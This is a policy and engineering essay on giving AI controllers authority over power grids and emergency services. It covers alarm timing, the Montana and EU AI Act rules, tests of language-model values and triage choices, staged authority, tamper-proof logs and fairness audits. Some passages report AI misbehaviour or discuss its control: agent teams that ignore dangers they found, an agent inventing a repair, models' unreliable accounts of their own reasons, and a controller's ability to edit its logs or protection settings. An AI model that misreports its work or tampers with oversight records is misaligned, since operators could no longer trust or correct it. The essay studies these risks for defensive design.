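An agent that asks about everything will overwhelm its operators, so researchers have tried to make agents choose their moments. An early test was the 2021 edition of Learning to Run a Power Network, a contest for AI agents on simulated grids. Marot and colleagues added an alarm to it, with these rules:

- The agent ran the grid through 24 simulated weeks, during which an opponent disconnected a line about once a day.
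- Each alarm used up one unit of the operator's attention. The agent regained 1.5 units a day and could save up no more than three.
- An alarm had to come between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, and ideally 35 minutes before. Anything later left an operator too little time to study the problem.
- An alarm that named the wrong one of three areas earned fewer points, and a failure without a valid alarm brought a heavy penalty.

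The best agent kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks and gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures. It raised the alarm for the other three only 10 minutes ahead, which was too late. The runner-up warned of four out of eight failures. For one of the others, it raised its last alarm 75 minutes ahead and then ran out of attention units.

Marot and colleagues also gave simple alarm rules to two test agents in 24 scenarios that both agents failed. The better rule gave a valid warning in 21 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 13 for a skilled agent, because the skilled agent had already solved the easy problems and failed for more complex reasons. Designers should expect better controllers to fail less often but with less warning.

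No human operators took part, so the contest measured the timing of alarms but not whether anyone could have used them. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how later contests moved to a larger grid with more wind and solar power. The agent that came third in 2021 searched ahead for trouble and used what it found to time its alarms. Its team won the 2022 contest with an improved version.

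Recent work treats the choice as a comparison of expected results. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small language model keeps updating its estimate of its own chance of success and hands over to a stronger model when that promises a better result. In a simplified version, p is the agent's chance of success, q is the helper's, and c is the cost of asking, measured as a share of the value of success. The agent should ask when

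p < q − c

If the helper succeeds 95% of the time and the penalty for asking is equivalent to 10 percentage points of success, the agent should ask whenever its own chance of success is below 85%. If a long queue raises the penalty to 50 points, it should ask only below 45%. This rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it succeeds about 90% of the time when its estimate is 90%. An agent that estimates its chance at 90% when the true figure is 60% will not ask even when the threshold is 85%. The paper's simulations also show this failure.

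*Learning to Ask* (2026) trained a small model to consult a larger one under a budget. The small model asked for help more often on harder problems. It more often asked about one specific part of a problem when the budget was tight, and more often passed on the whole task when the budget was generous. A controller could similarly save an operator's time by asking whether a particular bridge is open instead of requesting a complete evacuation plan. However, the helper in this study was another model, which does not get tired or frightened as a human operator might.

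### Questions for engineers and questions for officials

An engineer can answer the controller's factual questions, such as whether a line can carry another 20 MW for 15 minutes. Questions about who should bear a loss, such as which of two districts should lose power if the line cannot carry the load, should go to a public official unless an approved rule already settles them.

A controller often needs both a technical answer and a public decision, so it should ask for them separately. If it asks an engineer only whether to disconnect district A, the engineer may decide a public question while thinking it is technical. The message to the official should give the deadline, the options, who would lose what under each, and what the controller will do if nobody replies. The controller also needs a deputy to contact, since the official may be asleep or without a phone signal.

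San Francisco's blackout raised both kinds of question. A remote worker could judge whether a car should cross a junction. Deciding whether to stop the whole service meant weighing passengers who might be stranded against everyone who needed clear streets. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company did not cancel trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely. The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned a Waymo chief executive to ask for the cars' immediate removal.

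It is unclear whether the company suspended service because of that call. Either way, a private company weighed its riders' interests against the whole city's, and the mayor could only ask, because the state regulates robotaxis. It would be better to decide in advance which official can order a fleet off the streets, and under what conditions.

### Laws on returning to human control

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 has a reputation for requiring a way to shut down AI that controls critical infrastructure. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, still summarises it that way. The bill did begin with such a duty. As introduced, Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required operators to:

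- be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time";
- consider what disruption a full shutdown might cause;
- review and test, every year, a plan for running the facility without the AI.

Legislators removed all three duties before the bill passed. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, and the operator may write it after putting the system into service. The duty applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. An operator could comply without checking whether its staff can run the plant by hand. The Ohio General Assembly has considered a similar bill, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which also calls for risk management policies.

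The annual test was the most valuable part of the Montana bill. A switch that turns off the AI is little use if the people who take over have not run the system manually for years. The duty to consider disruption was also wise, because turning off a controller during a shortage could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but requiring an override does not ensure that anyone has time to use it.

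### When waiting for approval costs lives

The case against requiring human approval is strongest when delay does harm. Suppose a controller chooses routes for ambulances during a blackout. It picks a bad route 2% of the time, and each bad route adds 30 minutes to the trip. A dispatcher who checks every route catches half the errors, which saves an average of 18 seconds per trip (0.02 × 0.5 × 30 minutes). If each check delays the ambulance by more than 18 seconds, checking makes the average trip longer.

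Real emergencies give this argument some support. In April 2025, Spain's grid operators could not switch voltage equipment by hand fast enough. In the Eaton Fire, Los Angeles County took about 25 minutes to send evacuation orders that commanders had already requested. Anyone who insists on a human decision at every step has to account for the deaths that such delays can cause.

Average error rates can mislead, however, because a controller's mistakes may share a cause. If its map doesn't show that a bridge has collapsed, it may send every ambulance the wrong way, a risk that the error rate from ordinary days doesn't measure. A dispatcher watching all the routes can see ambulances turning back and stop the controller, without delaying each trip for approval. Error rates also don't show who has the right to decide. Software might issue correct quarantine orders more often than a health officer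 does, but the person confined would have nobody to question about the order.

Officials who make decisions before an emergency can keep control without causing delay. A fire chief who has thought through a threshold in the spring can let a controller send warnings within seconds in the autumn. For decisions that can't be made in advance, officials should state how long the controller may wait for an answer. If drills show that people regularly take longer, officials need to add staff, approve more cases in advance or choose a better fallback.

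## Testing an AI controller before giving it authority

Before officials let a controller act without human approval, they need evidence of what it will do. Average performance is weak evidence, because a controller can balance a grid well in 999 simulated emergencies and cut power to a hospital in the next. Tests must cover four requirements.

| Requirement | Test | Result that should block approval |
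|---|---|---|
| Follows the approved priority rule | Present cases that officials have already decided, then reword them and swap the options | The choice changes although the facts have not |
| Respects fixed limits | Search for inputs that push it over a limit, such as a false message or a large saving | A single breach |
| Recognises unfamiliar situations | Leave one kind of emergency out of its development, then simulate it | It carries on as normal |
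| Escalates when it should | Run drills in which people answer late or not at all | It treats silence as approval |

The third requirement has a precedent in safety standards for complex automated systems. Designers define the conditions a system is built for, and the system must detect when those conditions no longer hold and switch to a safe fallback. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed four fields, including power grids, and found that AI agents in all of them lack safety guarantees for changed conditions. Engineers could test whether a controller detects such a change and switches to its fallback by developing it on falls in frequency and then simulating the high voltage that blacked out Spain.

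The first requirement is especially hard to test in an agent built on a language model, because training may have left the model with priorities that nobody chose.

### How language models value lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each question in both orders, required an answer of A or B, and then fitted a score, called a utility, to every outcome. The larger the model, the better these scores predicted its choices.

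In a further experiment, each outcome was a number of lives saved in a particular country. The fitted score was a × ln N + b, where N is the number of lives and a and b depend on the country. For example, if the score were ln N + 1 for country X and ln N + 3.3 for country Y, one life in Y would score the same as about ten lives in X, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, one Japanese life scored the same as roughly ten American lives for GPT-4o.

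GPT-4o's scores for outcomes in general stayed highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors or relabelled the options. But every version forced a choice. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar effect in 24 models. When the models could answer that two options were equal or that it depended, they did so for 48.2% to 100% of the questions about their stated preferences.

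Khan and colleagues' result is reassuring about nationality, but it does not show what a controller would do in a shortage, when it has to cut somebody off. A written rule can settle ties by taking turns or drawing lots. Without such a rule, the controller may break ties based on any irrelevant detail.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences fit together. They wrote sequences of seven versions of an outcome, from worst to best, and had models compare each version with the same 30 other statements. A consistent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences kept the full order, although the models ranked two versions correctly about 97% of the time when they saw them side by side. The test is strict because one small dip counts as a failure. Models did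 best on outcomes about life and species, but even there, models with reasoning switched on kept the order 89% of the time, which is still too unreliable for deciding who loses power.

It is also unclear how far these scores guide behaviour. The largest models in Mazeika and colleagues' study picked the option they had scored highest on more than 60% of open-ended questions. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found no sign that models produced better work when an outcome they scored highly was at stake.

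### Choosing between two patients

Experiments on scarce medical care come closer to a controller's task. In October 2025, Gandhi and Balas asked OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest to choose between two patients 30,618 times (*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, 2026). The chosen patient would receive care such as a place in a home monitoring programme, and the instructions said that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit.

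The model chose whichever patient came first in 76.6% of cases. After correcting for order, Gandhi and Balas estimated that it would choose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise identical white patient 80.7% of the time, and a high-status professional over an hourly worker only 30.5% of the time. No hospital had approved these weightings, though some people would defend favouring disadvantaged groups. The model could not toss a coin or refer the case to a doctor, which probably exaggerated the effects.

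A utility can easily copy this test by swapping the order of two districts, or changing their names and average incomes, while keeping the electrical load and medical needs the same. If the rule gives no weight to the changed details, the controller's choice should stay the same.

Two studies of kidney transplants show how much a model's answers depend on the case. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues found that models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could flip a coin. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce described two patients who differed only in that one had harmed their own health, for example by smoking. Most of the 19 model configurations chose at random in nearly every case. Among human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient who had not harmed their own health, compared with 9.4% of responses from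 reasoning models. The models still favored chance after several rewordings, so Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the scenario.

The models may have the better view, since ethicists disagree about whether patients should lose priority for past behaviour. Models and people rated the patient's responsibility for that behaviour almost identically, at 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. Testers who asked only for moral opinions would therefore have missed the disagreement about who gets the kidney.

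The wording of a prompt can also strongly affect a model's answers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier trolley-problem experiment with four models. After the prompt was reworded to remove flaws such as asking for advice and referring to the dilemma only by name, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99% to 100% of the time, like the other three. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), all 12 models looked beyond the two original options more often when the prompt emphasised resolving the conflict than when it was neutral. A designer who wants an agent to consider delivering a battery before cutting power to a ventilator user should therefore say so in its instructions.

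### Writing the weights down

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, studied what happens when people do state the weights. Their models decided whether patients needed emergency care. Let r be the cost of missing an emergency divided by the cost of an unnecessary referral, and p the chance that the case is an emergency. Not referring the patient has an expected cost of p × r, and referring has an expected cost of 1 − p. The model should therefore refer when

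p > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

If a missed emergency is ten times as costly, the threshold is about 9%. If the two errors are equally costly, it is 50%.

Yamin and colleagues asked each model separately for its probability estimate and its decision, then worked out which ratio r best explained the decisions. When nobody stated a ratio, the implied one varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning. Stating a ratio improved the decisions of GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only 48% of clear emergencies in an earlier test. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% without more unnecessary referrals.

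Stating the ratio worked better with some models than with others. GPT-5.4 followed it closely. Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the ratio was extreme. With its reasoning turned down, GPT-5-mini barely adjusted.

A safer design has the model estimate the probability and a conventional program apply the threshold. In a hypothetical case, the model estimates a 12% chance that a home due to lose power has an unregistered ventilator. If officials consider missing a ventilator ten times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 9% and the program sends a crew. At a ratio of five, the threshold rises to 17% and no crew is sent. Anyone can inspect the ratio, and engineers can check separately whether the model's estimates are calibrated.

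### When several agents share the work

A utility might have one agent forecast demand, another choose feeders and a third write alerts. Testing each agent alone can miss how they behave together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions told them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

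With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

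Agents in the sepsis teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to run the whole program on patient data or to fix a danger when they found one. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. It accounted for most of the gap in the sepsis task but explained the news task less well.

Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents.

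Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and none of the tasks involved infrastructure. But an agent that chooses feeders could leave the list of ventilator users to the agent that forecasts demand. Utilities should test the assembled team and give one agent the job of checking the final plan. Matching a single agent is also a modest standard, because the single agent in the sepsis task chose its own balance between money and lives.

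### Replays, simulators and shadow running

Engineers can replay a past emergency by feeding the controller the measurements that operators had at each moment. A replay of the 2021 Texas shortage, for example, would show whether the controller warned in time that operators would be unable to rotate the outages. But the records show only what followed from the operators' decisions. If the controller cuts a different feeder, engineers need a simulator of the grid's physics to calculate the result. The official inquiry may also be in a language model's training data, so engineers should change the names, dates and sequence of faults.

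Simulators can produce thousands of emergencies, including ones that have never happened. Rojas and colleagues suggest judging grid agents on how well they do the task, whether their numbers come from trusted software and pass a check, whether they report honestly and fail safely, and how much time and money they use. Safe failure deserves the most attention, because their repair agent left more than half of its simulated cases unfixed. In their design, the system retries a limited number of times and then reports failure so an operator can take over. An agent that invented a repair would be far more dangerous, even if it fixed a few more cases.

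Rojas and colleagues found that existing grid agents have no shared test procedure, so regulators cannot easily compare suppliers' results. Engineers should test the language model with and without its safeguards. If only the safeguards prevent forbidden actions, they need as much testing as the model.

In shadow running, the controller receives live data and records what it would do, but it has no connection to the switches. This exposes it to broken sensors and late messages that a simulator may leave out. Reviewers then examine every case where the controller's choice differs from the operators', since either may be wrong. Shadow running can't test how the controller handles the results of its own actions, because only the operators' decisions are carried out.

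### Widening authority in stages

A controller that passes these tests can gain authority gradually.

| Stage | What the controller may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Control a simulated grid | No breach of a fixed limit, and consistent choices in reworded cases |
| Shadow running | Record what it would do | Reviewers find no dangerous proposal, and it notices faulty data |
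| Approval | Act when an operator agrees | Operators catch errors that testers have planted |
| Limited authority | Act alone on a few feeders, up to a fixed load | Safe results in real use and in drills without communications |
| Wider authority | Act alone across a larger area | Regular retests to keep its authority |

A controller needs to pass through the stages separately for each type of action, because success at switching voltage equipment does not show that it can choose which homes to disconnect. Al-Refai and colleagues favour something similar to the graded certification used for aircraft and cars.

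A controller should return to an earlier stage after an update. Gandhi and Balas tested a model whose name can refer to different versions from month to month, and they recommend repeating the tests after each change. A utility should therefore stay on the version it has approved and refuse automatic updates.

### Too few emergencies to prove safety

Real emergencies are too rare to prove that a controller is safe. If it handles n independent emergencies without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 emergencies, or 30,000 years on a grid that has one major loss of generation a decade.

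Simulations can supply some of the missing evidence, but they all depend on the simulator's assumptions. For example, ten thousand simulated drops in frequency would not have revealed Spain's high-voltage problem.

Safety engineers in industries such as nuclear power have long added independent protection rather than rely on proving that the main controller is nearly perfect. A simpler device, with its own sensors and power supply, blocks dangerous commands or shuts equipment down. Engineers can test this device thoroughly because it does so little. On a grid, it could block any command from the AI controller that would disconnect a hospital's feeder or more than a set load at once.

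Suppose an AI controller gives a dangerous order in one emergency out of 100, and the device fails to block it one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous order gets through in one emergency out of 100,000. Engineers need only about 300 trials without a dangerous order to support the one-in-100 figure for the AI, and they can run those trials in a good simulator.

This calculation is wrong if the two systems share a weakness. If both rely on a sensor that gives a misleading reading in one emergency out of 5,000, dangerous orders get through at least 20 times as often as calculated. The AI controller must therefore be unable to change the device's settings, and the device should not take its measurements from the AI.

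Blocking bad orders doesn't help when the controller fails to act. On a grid, underfrequency relays already cover that case by automatically disconnecting load when the frequency drops too low. For quarantine, the equivalent is an order that expires unless a health officer renews it.

A simple protection device can keep a hospital connected and cap the hours that any feeder is off, but it cannot check whether the AI has a fair reason for disconnecting one permitted district rather than another. Before officials let a controller act alone, they should work out the worst it could do without triggering the protection and decide whether they would accept that.

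## Records, audits, appeals and compensation

Even a well-tested controller will sometimes cut off the wrong street or keep the wrong person at home. The people affected can challenge the decision only if a record shows what information the controller had, what it did and who allowed it.

### What a controller should write down

In the hypothetical heatwave used to illustrate the proportionality test, a city was 60 MW short of power for an evening. Suppose the controller uses the 36 MW that factories have agreed to give up and rotates the other 24 MW of cuts among 32,000 homes, an hour at a time. It might record the first hour as follows.

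| Item | Sample entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Action | Opened feeders K1 to K4 at 17:00 and reconnected them by 18:00 |
| Inputs | 15:40 forecast of a 60 MW shortage; 24.1 MW measured on the four feeders at 16:59; that morning's register of medical-equipment users |
| Authority | Grid operator's order, valid until 21:00; signature verified at 15:52 |
| Rule | Priority rule, version 7, which the regulator approved in March: at most one hour per feeder |
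| Software | Model version, settings and written instructions in use |
| Options rejected | Cutting 60 MW from homes, because factories could supply 36 MW; the same 8,000 homes for four hours, because of the one-hour limit; feeder K5, because a ventilator user there had no confirmed battery |
| Approval | Duty manager, at 16:21, after four minutes with the plan |
| People affected | 8,000 homes, three of them on the register; all three confirmed working batteries by 16:18 |
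| Result | 23.6 MW of relief; at 17:08 an unregistered resident called about an oxygen machine, and a crew delivered a battery at 17:26 |

A court would need a record of the rejected options to apply the necessity step of the proportionality test. An optimiser may compare millions of plans, so it should keep only the best few, along with the list of measures it had available. If nobody had entered the factory contracts, their absence from that list would reveal the mistake.

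The software row is there because the inputs alone do not determine what an AI system does. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that such systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on nondeterministic models as well as on data, configurations and policies. An engineer who feeds the same measurements to the same agent a month later may therefore get a different plan, so the record has to contain the original output, every message the agent read and every result its tools returned. It can also include the agent's explanation, but investigators should check that against the rest of the record because a language model's account of its own reasons can be wrong.

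A relay that acts within a second can store little more than the time and the frequency. The reasons for its action are in the approved settings, which the utility should keep as long as it keeps the relay's data.

The controller must not be able to edit its own records. A common safeguard is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so that changing an old entry invalidates every later code. A second copy held by the regulator stops the utility from rewriting the whole chain undetected. Patients' names and addresses belong in a separate file with tighter access, since the published version needs only the number of patients.

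### What utilities can reconstruct now

Few utilities seem to have records like this for their AI systems. In October 2026, an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, though this was one person's estimate. Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI, which suggests that utilities know about the problem.

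Several companies can contribute to one decision. For example, a utility might own the switches while one supplier runs the agent and another runs the language model behind it. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The utility's contracts should therefore require each supplier to hand over its logs after an emergency.

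New York's regulator has started by requiring electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, Utility Dive reports. Its order of 17 September 2026 gave them 60 days. The regulator will compare those policies with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so an optimiser counts as well as an agent.

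According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must report twice a year and say whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. The first inventories were due in mid-November.

From an inventory, the commission would learn that a utility uses AI to choose feeders, but not why a particular feeder lost power on a particular night. The commission could address this by picking a few past actions from each inventory and asking the utility to reconstruct them within a week, since a utility that cannot do this on a routine day will not manage it after a blackout.

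### How grid engineers review a failure

Grid companies already have a good system for investigating equipment. In the United States it works roughly like this:

1. An operator that sheds 100 MW or more under its emergency policy notifies the Energy Department within an hour.
2. Engineers collect recordings from across the grid. NERC's standard for these recorders requires their clocks to agree with universal time to within two milliseconds, so that investigators can put events in order.
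3. Analysts reconstruct the sequence, separate the first fault from the failures that followed, and share lessons with other companies.
4. After a serious event, regulators investigate whether anyone broke a rule and whether the rules were good enough.

The stages take different amounts of time. The British grid operator published its technical report four weeks after the power cut of August 2019, and Ofgem finished its investigation and agreed payments with the companies in January 2020. FERC and NERC published their full report on the Texas blackouts nine months after the storm.

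Data can disappear before an investigator asks for it. The NERC standard requires grid companies to keep their recordings retrievable for only ten days. If the AI controller's log is kept only that long, a customer who complains after two weeks will find the records gone. The controller should automatically copy its records to permanent storage whenever it imposes a loss.

This process is designed to explain why the frequency fell or a generator tripped. Investigators do not routinely identify which neighbourhoods lost power so that the grid could recover, and in Texas an outside researcher had to estimate this from satellite images. Regulators could add this information to every review of load shedding, since a controller's log would already contain most of it.

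### Auditing who bore the cuts

An auditor first has to choose whom to compare. In a hypothetical city, 100 feeders each serve 1,000 homes, and 40 of them are in poorer areas. Hospitals and other critical sites are mostly elsewhere, so the controller is allowed to cut power to 36 of the 40 feeders in poorer areas but only 30 of the other 60. It cuts power to 33 feeders on each of two nights.

| | Poorer areas | Other areas | Ratio |
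|---|---|---|---|
| First night: feeders cut | 18 | 15 | |
| As a share of all feeders | 45% | 25% | 1.8 |
| As a share of feeders it may cut | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Second night: feeders cut | 24 | 9 | |
| As a share of all feeders | 60% | 15% | 4.0 |
| As a share of feeders it may cut | 67% | 30% | 2.2 |

On the first night, homes in poorer areas were 1.8 times as likely to lose power as homes in richer areas, although the controller treated all the feeders it was allowed to cut the same way. The whole gap came from the exemptions and from the wiring, which keeps power on for homes that share a feeder with an exempt hospital. Replacing the software would not narrow this gap, so the utility would have to wire critical sites separately or compensate by giving the exempt areas a larger share of some other burden. On the second night, the controller itself widened the gap, and engineers should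 find out how.

Auditors need to compare all feeders as well as permitted feeders alone. If they look only at all feeders, they may blame the algorithm for disparities caused by the wiring, and if they look only at permitted feeders, they may overlook unfairness in the utility's list of exemptions. More refined audits have the same problem. If auditors compare only feeders with the same criticality value, and engineers set those values too low in poorer areas, the comparison hides the bias it was meant to find.

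A threshold for concern should specify how large a disparity must be and include a test of whether chance could explain it. American employment regulators have long used a four-fifths rule, under which they look more closely at a hiring practice if one group's success rate is below 80% of the highest group's. A regulator could open an inquiry when one area's rate of outages is more than 1.25 times another's. It should compare the rates at which groups lose power, not the rates at which they keep it. If 2% of one group and 1% of another lose power, the first group's risk is double, but the shares that keep power, 98% and 99%, are almost the same.

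The test for chance measures how often a lottery would produce a gap at least as large. If a lottery picked 33 of the 66 permitted feeders, it would take 24 or more from the poorer areas about once in 330 nights, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the second night. Had the controller cut 20 feeders there and 13 elsewhere, the ratio would be 1.28, still above 1.25, but a lottery would produce a ratio at least that high on nearly one night in four. In that case, the regulator should wait for more data. Auditors must count feeders, not homes, in this test, because the thousand homes on a feeder all lose power together, and counting them separately would make almost any gap look significant.

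An audit by ethnic group requires sensitive data. In the EU, this year's amendments to the AI Act, published online in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now allow companies that use AI to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect serious bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The law does not require these companies to run such checks.

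### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI cover a grid or traffic controller if it serves as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of "safety component" because legislators thought the old one was unclear and could cover too much. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

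A controller that chooses which feeders to disconnect during a shortage very probably qualifies, because its failure could black out a region. A supplier might describe it as a tool for "performance optimisation", but it should still qualify, because the test is what happens when it fails.

| Provision | Does it cover infrastructure safety components? |
|---|---|
| Automatic logs, which companies keep for at least six months | Yes |
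| Human oversight by people with the competence, training and authority for it | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes, but less fully if other EU law already requires equivalent reports |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use | No |
| Individual right to an explanation | No |

The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so an infrastructure log need not include the options the agent rejected or the people affected. The six months for which logs must be kept is also too short, given that the inquiry into the Texas blackouts took nine.

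Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents as 15 days in general, ten days if someone may have died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

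Under that draft, however, companies that already report incidents under the EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, would report only rights violations under the AI Act. A utility would report a death under the rules for its sector and a discriminatory pattern of power cuts under the AI Act. But the Act does not require the utility to carry out the audit it would need to notice such a pattern.

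### Two exemptions and a delay

The AI Act exempts infrastructure from the fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 27*; Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025, *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*). The assessment would have been useful there because Article 27 requires it to cover the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, the arrangements for human oversight, and the internal governance and complaint procedures if something goes wrong. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry it out for most other high-risk systems in the Act's list.

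The right to an explanation has the same gap. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* entitles people to learn the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them and the role an AI system played in it, but it excludes AI systems used as safety components in infrastructure.

Neither article gives a reason for its exemption. A plausible one is that legislators had in mind equipment such as a water-pressure monitor, which protects a pipe and makes no decisions about people. That reasoning fails for a controller that chooses whose power to cut. The exemptions also produce inconsistent results. Both provisions apply to AI that prioritizes ambulance dispatch, which the Act lists in a different category, so a patient could ask why software sent an ambulance elsewhere but not why it cut power to their ventilator.

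Most of the duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Legislators cited late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, calls the amendments a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply".

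The postponement covers only the part of the Act that classifies high-risk systems and sets the main duties for them. The rules on incident reports and the right to an explanation are in a later chapter, which still applies from August 2026. But both depend on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on either before then.

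Older systems may remain exempt from the EU AI Act for much longer. If a private utility puts a controller into service before December 2027, the Act will cover it only after a significant change to its design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National regulators can fill these gaps by requiring logs, explanations and rights assessments in utility licences. They may have to train people to do the assessments, since the EU's fundamental-rights agency found that many who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

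### Correcting a record during the emergency

Some complaints need a response before a regulator can review them. In the sample entry, the resident with the oxygen machine needed help within minutes, and an apology in the spring would not have helped.

An operator can handle such calls quickly by accepting only factual corrections to the register, such as a report of an oxygen machine with a 30-minute battery. The person answering the phone at 5:08 pm can't act on an argument that richer districts should lose power first, because they have no authority to change the rule.

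When a caller claims a medical need, the utility should send a battery first and check the claim later. Suppose 100 people call, 20 of them are mistaken or lying, and each battery costs $1,000 to send. Believing everyone wastes $20,000. Demanding a doctor's letter first would save that money but might kill one of the other 80. The controller should also exclude the caller's feeder from further cuts until a crew confirms that the battery works.

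The correction then has to reach every copy of the record. If the traffic, evacuation and grid controllers each hold their own list of people who need help, a fix in one leaves the others wrong. An AI agent may also have already used the old information in a plan, so a correction should trigger replanning. Because an attacker could disable load shedding by registering false patients on every feeder, a second person should approve any large batch of changes.

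Data-protection law is too slow for appeals in an emergency. Europeans have a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay, but an organisation normally has up to a month to respond. People in Israel who appealed against isolation orders had to stay at home until the Health Ministry answered, and many could not get through by phone. A controller that restricts someone's liberty should therefore have an appeals line with dedicated staff, and the restriction should lapse if nobody answers within a set time.

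### Appeals after the event

After the emergency, residents can challenge a decision only if they get an explanation specific enough to argue with. A notice that an algorithm balanced the grid would give them nothing to dispute. The utility could instead write, "Your home lost power from 5 pm to 6 pm because it is on feeder K2, which serves no critical site and had gone longest without a cut." A resident who knows that a clinic opened on K2 last year could then show that the utility was wrong.

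The reviewer must be independent of the people who approved the cut and able to read the full record, including parts withheld from the public for security reasons. A reviewer who finds a mistake should be able to correct the register, order payment and send a faulty rule back to the regulator.

Individual appeals are a poor way to detect patterns. If 50 residents of poorer areas complain, a reviewer might correctly tell each one that their feeder was on the permitted list, and never ask why nearly every feeder in those areas was on it. The reviewer should therefore pass the complaints to whoever runs the statistical audit. The regulator should also let community groups request an audit without first finding a resident who can prove an error.

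### Why a justified harm may leave a debt

An appeal may also show that nobody made a mistake. The controller may have followed a fair rule and protected the city, while some people still lost food, wages or a night's sleep. Philosophers and judges have used examples about storms to decide whether anyone owes those people something.

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to stay alive. Almost everyone agrees that the hiker may do this but should pay the owner afterwards. Judith Jarvis Thomson explained how both can be true by distinguishing between infringing a right and violating it. Any act against a right infringes it, but the act violates the right only if it is also wrong. The hiker has a good enough reason to infringe the owner's right, but the owner still has that right and is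 therefore owed compensation.

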